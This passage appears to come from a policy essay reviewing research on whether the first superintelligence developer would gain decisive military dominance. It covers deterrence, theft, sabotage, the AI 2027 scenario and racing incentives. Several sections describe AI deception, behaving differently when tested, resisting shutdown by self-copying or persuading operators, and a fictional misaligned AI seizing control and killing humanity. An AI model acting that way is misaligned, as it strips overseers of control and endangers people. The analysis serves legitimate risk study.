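AI companies have sometimes expected leads to become permanent sooner than this. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. There is little sign of this yet, since the lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands three times in 2026. But the prediction was about later generations of models, so it could still come true.

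### From intelligence to military power

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. He credits the American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi ones.

He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, similar to the technological lead in the Gulf War. But a three-month lead, which is typical among AI companies, would be worth only two and a half years. Military technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as usual to turn three months into 20 years.

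Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. The first superintelligences might disable an enemy's forces by hacking, before anyone could build new weapons. A short lead could plausibly be enough for attacks on computer systems, but most of the other advantages he describes depend on physical production. He expects robot factories to make billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, and allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead of others.

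Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and think AI is rather unlikely to bring quick military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics is slow. A developer might therefore need to keep its lead for years after building superintelligence to achieve dominance.

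Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence can't be militarily decisive unless it can stop a rival from retaliating. Even if a surprise attack destroyed 99% of a rival's 500 warheads, the remaining five could devastate five cities. The United States might win an all-out war against China, but Katzke and Futerman think the risk of losing even one major city would deter it from starting it.

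Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could meet this standard. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones might sabotage warheads, and factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Hendrycks and colleagues add a "fog of war machine", which would deceive an enemy so elaborately that it couldn't tell what was happening.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. An attacker has to find nearly all of a state's weapons, because a few surviving ones are enough for deterrence. The defender could also use AI, though this would hardly matter if the attacker's AI were far enough ahead.

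Rendall and colleagues reply that nobody is in a good position to judge. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to confidence that deterrents would survive, but it applies equally to Aschenbrenner's confidence that they wouldn't.

The leader may not need to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons to benefit enormously. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", which might come from a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A nuclear-armed rival could still refuse to surrender. But to reach superintelligence first, the leader only has to keep its rivals from catching up for long enough, and a few well-chosen cyberattacks on their data centres might achieve that.

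To dominate the world, a company would first have to control the state it operates in or become part of that state, since it has no army and the police can enter its offices. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed.

### What others could do in three months or five years

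The length of the transition determines which responses are possible:

| Response | In three months | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Spies need to have access already | Spies have many chances, and rivals have time to build on what they steal |
| Sabotage | Rivals need plans and targets in advance | Rivals can attack repeatedly, but the leader can also improve its defences |
| State takeover | The government can take control of an existing company | The government can combine several companies or build its own project |
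| Merger | Two companies can agree to share models | Two companies can combine their staff, chips and research |
| Agreement | Leaders can call an emergency pause if they already have a way to check it | States can negotiate a treaty with inspections |
| Public pressure | The public may not know what is happening | Voters can replace governments, and legislatures can pass laws |

Katzke and Futerman think China would probably notice an American superintelligence project from its energy use, construction, supply chains and its researchers' activities. These are good signs of a large new project, but they are less useful if the final acceleration comes from better software in existing data centres. In a three-month transition, the public might hear about the first AGI only after superintelligence existed.

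A follower's computing power would also depend on how long the transition lasted. If world AI capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 80% of the capacity at the end of a three-month transition would have existed at the start, compared with about 1% for a five-year transition. A follower in a short transition would therefore have to use the chips it already had, while in a long one the lead in computing power would depend almost entirely on who bought the most chips after the transition began.

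Theft is the response most likely to work quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5.

Aschenbrenner worries about theft as much as his critics do. He writes that if China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and if it took fewer precautions, it might reach superintelligence first. So even in his view, the first AGI developer could lose. He favours much stricter security, but Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma. Rivals can keep pace with the leader if they can steal its work, but they may decide to attack if they can't. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, where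 a single strike could do more damage.

A state takeover could make the leader more secure, but if the government's project then built the first superintelligence, the company would have been first only to AGI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that to succeed, an American national project would have to keep its lead, avoid war, overcome any hardware and software limits, keep advanced AI away from terrorists, prevent misalignment, turn its capabilities into a decisive advantage, and avoid an authoritarian power grab at home. They think pursuing such a project would be unacceptably dangerous.

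Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a national project. They imagine the government sending AI chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, to a desert compound that satellites could easily observe and missiles could reach. Such a project might start with a longer lead than any company has, because it could pool several companies' chips and ideas, but every rival would know its purpose.

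### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already restrains states. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. A state that tries to build superintelligence alone threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to try.

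The attacks could escalate in stages. Spies would first gather information about the project. Insiders or hackers could then quietly damage training runs, which often go wrong anyway, so the developer might not realise anyone had interfered. If that failed, rivals could openly attack the computers, cooling systems or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

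The leader would find it hard to protect its data centres by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still recruit insiders, hack the computers or attack during construction. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say clearly what they would attack, place large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

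Sabotage would work like a forced pause and could erase the leading developer's advantage. But a country that sabotaged only the leading American company might help a second American company reach superintelligence first. To prevent any American company from doing so, China would have to threaten every American developer that was close.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game that suggests states might carry out such attacks. In its race to transformative AI, the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. But in a three-month transition,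 the evidence might come too late.

Barnett and Scher explain that the scheme also requires projects to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists, but open enough for other states to monitor and sabotage. This balance would be hard to maintain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and distributed training to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. AI systems might also fix security flaws so thoroughly that cyberattacks stopped working, leaving missiles as the only credible threat.

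Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because even a temporary delay could give people time to work on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades either. Deterrence seems most useful against a slow project that depends on large, visible data centres. A fast transition driven by software would be more dangerous to rivals and harder for them to detect and stop.

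### One company's lead in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2026, its Chinese rival DeepCent is about six months behind. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. The United States responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has isolated its main data centres from outside networks.

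OpenBrain keeps improving its models by using them for research, and in July it announces that it has achieved AGI. By the autumn it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. DeepCent is only about two months behind. Then a leak reveals evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. The government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain jointly with the company's leaders, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

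The story has two endings. In the first, the committee decides it can't risk slowing down. Agent-4 designs a superintelligent successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned. In 2030 the AI system that results from the deal kills humanity.

In the second ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, discovers that it has been deceiving people, and replaces it with systems that are easier to monitor. The president makes other American companies give up most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from about 20% to about 50%. The slowdown uses up much of OpenBrain's lead, but the extra chips help it reach superintelligence first. Humanity survives, but a small group on the committee now has enormous power.

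OpenBrain is first to both milestones in each ending, and the overtaking condition from the growth models helps explain why. In the first ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence about five months after announcing AGI. With a lag of two months, DeepCent would have to be more than 1.67 times as fast to overtake it, and DeepCent has less computing power. The theft therefore reduces OpenBrain's lead but doesn't change who wins. If the transition had taken two years, DeepCent would have needed to be only about 9% faster.

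A scenario like this can show how theft, secrecy and government involvement might interact and which assumptions the outcome depends on, but not how likely the outcome is. Every added detail makes the whole story less probable, even if it makes the story easier to believe. The story would not be obviously less plausible if the cyberattacks on DeepCent had succeeded, or if China had attacked an American data centre.

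Two choices in the scenario make OpenBrain's position look safer than a real leader's might be. No American competitor seriously threatens it, but real American companies have taken the lead from one another many times. OpenBrain also takes only about nine months to get from an AI that can do all its coding to superintelligence, at most half the time two of the scenario's authors later expected.

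### Whether the developer would control what it built

The dominance doctrine assumes that the developer will control its superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think this is the most important assumption to question. A race might have no human winner, because the system could end up with the power its developer had hoped to gain.

Some researchers argue that the first developer might not be able to control a superintelligence. Training rewards an AI system for doing what its trainers want, but the trainers don't know why it does so, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Current systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. More power and resources would help a system with almost any goal, so a superintelligence could harm people without hating them. It could resist being switched off by copying itself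 to other computers, persuading its operators, or offering to help another government.

Katzke and Futerman point out that the extremely fast progress needed for a decisive advantage also makes control harder, because it leaves developers very little time to find new methods. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armies would be equally dangerous to its developer. Hendrycks and colleagues think that fully automated AI research at maximum speed would be highly likely to lead to a loss of control.

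A faster transition makes the first developer more likely to have a system powerful enough to dominate the world, but less likely to control it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a slow transition gives the developer a 20% chance of having such a system and, if it does, a 90% chance of controlling it. Its chance of a decisive advantage, which requires both, is 18%. If a fast transition raises the first figure to 80% but lowers the second to 30%, the chance of a decisive advantage rises only to 24%, while the chance that the developer has such a system but can't control it rises from 2% to 56%.

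The developer could be the first to build superintelligence even if it couldn't control it. But if its AGI escaped, obtained computers elsewhere and built a superintelligence by itself, no organisation would have been first to superintelligence. The first ending of AI 2027 comes close to this, since Agent-4 designs Agent-5 for its own purposes, though it does so on OpenBrain's computers.

None of this is certain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Some people expect AI systems to help solve the problem. But aligning AI, so that it does what its developers intend, would remove only some of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that people could still misuse an aligned AGI, or start a war to prevent someone else from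 having one.

### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner accepts many of these dangers and sees them as reasons to race. He argues that if China is going to build superintelligence anyway, American restraint would mostly change who gets it first. He fears that a dictator with a loyal robot army and police force would never have to worry about a coup or a popular uprising. Such a dictatorship could be permanent, so he thinks democracies should accept considerable risk to prevent it.

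He also argues that a lead can improve safety. A developer might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and it could do so with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. Once the United States was close to winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they take seriously the argument that researchers may need advanced AI systems to learn how to make such systems safe.

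The gaps between AI developers so far give the argument about safety some support. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so the United States could pause for six months and still be slightly ahead. But the leading American companies are typically only about three months apart, so the country would benefit only if they paused together. A successful theft could also eliminate most of the seven-month lead.

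Katzke and Futerman illustrate how a state could decide to race despite knowing the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control. If they don't build it, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider equally disastrous. Racing then looks safer. However, if racing also brought a 15% risk of nuclear war, its total risk would be about 24%, and holding back would be safer. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million, far below even the original 10%.

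The 20% in this example isn't fixed either, because China's decision may depend on what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one. The United States also hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They don't take a position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

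Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even imperfect inspections might give it that much confidence.

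This result depends heavily on the value assigned to winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, holding back would be the better choice only if the chance that the rival was also holding back were above 50%. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Aschenbrenner would choose a high number because he expects the winner to control superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage from it. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they think even a successful race would probably lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home.

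They also disagree about whether an agreement could last. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be very unstable, because a state could gain so much by secretly breaking it. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could distinguish the enormous data centres needed for superintelligence from most other uses of AI, at least with current methods. They acknowledge that this would become harder if better algorithms or distributed training made such sites unnecessary. If the transition took five years, states could negotiate inspections after the first AGI appeared, but if it took three months, they would need to have inspections in place beforehand.
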